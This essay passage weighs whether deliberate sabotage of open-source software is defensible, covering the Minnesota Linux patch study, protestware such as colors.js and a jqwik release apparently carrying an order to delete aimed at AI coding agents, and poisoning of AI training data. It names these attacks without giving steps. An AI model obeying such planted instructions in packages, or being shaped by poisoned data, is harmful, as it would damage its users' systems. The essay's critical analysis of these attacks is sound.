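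Other researchers objected to the study when it became public that November. In April 2021, members of the group sent some poor patches from a different, honest project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, took them for another trick, asked the community to reject everything from the university, and began reviewing its past work. More than 80 developers helped, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*.

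Linux kernel developers re-examined 435 past changes from the University of Minnesota and found 349 of them correct. Another 39 still needed fixing, and the rest had already been repaired, no longer mattered, or raised no obvious concern. The review did some good by finding real mistakes. But the university says these were honest mistakes, and nobody checked whether 435 changes from other contributors would have contained fewer.

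The researchers apologised in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) for a "breach of the shared trust". They said they hadn't asked permission because doing so would have put the maintainers on the lookout for bad patches. Two days later Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew their paper, partly so that nobody would take it as a model. It's FOSS reported that Kroah-Hartman replied to the apology by pointing to the actions the Linux Foundation had demanded of the university. The board then recommended that the university have an experienced developer check its patches before submission, and warned that they would be poorly received until it did.

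Their reason for secrecy resembles a reply Link might give, that a plain warning would have defeated the purpose. But they could have got permission without spoiling the test. In the discussion under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), a reader compared the study to the fake scam emails that employers send to see which staff will click. Another replied that someone senior approves those emails. Wu and Lu similarly wrote that they should have asked community leaders for approval first.

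The reaction also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. One LWN reader thought Kroah-Hartman shouldn't have had the power to ban a whole university. Machek (2021), a Linux developer, pointed out in an email that there had been no deception in 2021, yet in late April other developers were still describing the university's patches as sent in bad faith. He asked whether those developers owed the researchers an apology too.

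### Was the trust deserved in the first place?

Some people think users should have been less trusting all along. One commenter on colors.js wrote that anyone who suffered serious disruption had brought it on themselves, since nobody had forced them to install the latest version without checking it. This is partly right. Help Net Security's *Open-source attacks move through normal development workflows* summarises a study of 2025 that found criminals using routine updates of popular packages to spread malware. Someone who installed every update unchecked on a machine that held customers' data was already taking a serious risk before any protests against AI.

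People benefit from losing misplaced trust, that is, trust beyond what a person or tool deserves. A programmer who wrongly believes that an agent will ignore every hostile instruction is safer after learning otherwise. Customers likewise benefit from losing trust in an AI vendor that exaggerates how reliable its product is.

Programmers had good reason to trust jqwik before May 2026. As far as anyone knows, Link had maintained it for about ten years without harming its users. Link made that trust misplaced by adding the order to delete. When a saboteur tells users they shouldn't have trusted the saboteur, the claim is true only because of the sabotage.

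Only goodwill stops a sole maintainer from harming users. A saboteur could defend the act as exposing this weakness, but colors.js and node-ipc had already made it obvious in 2022. The Minnesota study would have been more informative if the flawed patches had got through, because many people believed that Linux's reviewers would catch them. The reviewers did catch them, so that trust was reasonable, though three patches are a small test.

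Another defence of sabotage is that AI companies broke trust first, by training commercial models on work that people had shared for others to read and build on. That may be a good reason to stop trusting those companies, but a maintainer who sabotages a package breaks the trust of its users.

Poisoned data, as in Poison Fountain, is at least aimed at the companies. Trust works differently here because web pages come from millions of people, most of whom have no reputation that a model developer could check. A company that fears poison can discard small, unknown sites and pay large publishers for their text. Opponents of AI may be glad to be left out, but people who use public web archives for other purposes, such as studying how language changes, may not be able to pay for a cleaner collection.

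### Who pays for the extra suspicion?

Much of the harm falls on volunteers. After the Minnesota study became public, Linux reviewers couldn't tell which patches from newcomers might be deliberately bad. Tarreau (2021), another Linux developer, pointed out that some people review patches in the evening, unpaid, in reply to a critic who thought only corporations had lost time and money. Honest newcomers are harmed too, because a reviewer who suspects a trick is less likely to spend an hour teaching a beginner.

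Large companies can cope with sabotage better than small users can. Brady (2026), in *Case Study*, published by a professional association for IT specialists, tells organisations to regard protestware as a significant risk. A bank can assign staff to that more easily than a student or a two-person charity. One contributor to the node-ipc discussion feared that such sabotage would help a few corporate giants, because users would feel safer with them. That would work against the aims of the maintainer of colors.js, who was protesting against large companies, and of anyone who opposes AI because it concentrates power.

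Distrust could even increase the use of AI. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* presents replacements, written with help from language models, for the 39 Python libraries. The replacements need no outside packages, and one selling point is that users no longer have to trust 128 maintainer accounts. Programmers who are nervous about human maintainers may find that attractive, although they then have to trust the model and whoever checked its work.

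Suspicion also leads people to delay updates. Waiting a few weeks before installing a new version is a reasonable precaution, since users noticed the changes to both colors.js and jqwik within about two days. But waiting works only if someone else installs the version first, and it leaves known flaws unfixed. Attackers can now quickly work out those flaws from the patches. A project could install security fixes at once and delay everything else, but it would usually have to rely on the maintainer to say which updates are security fixes.
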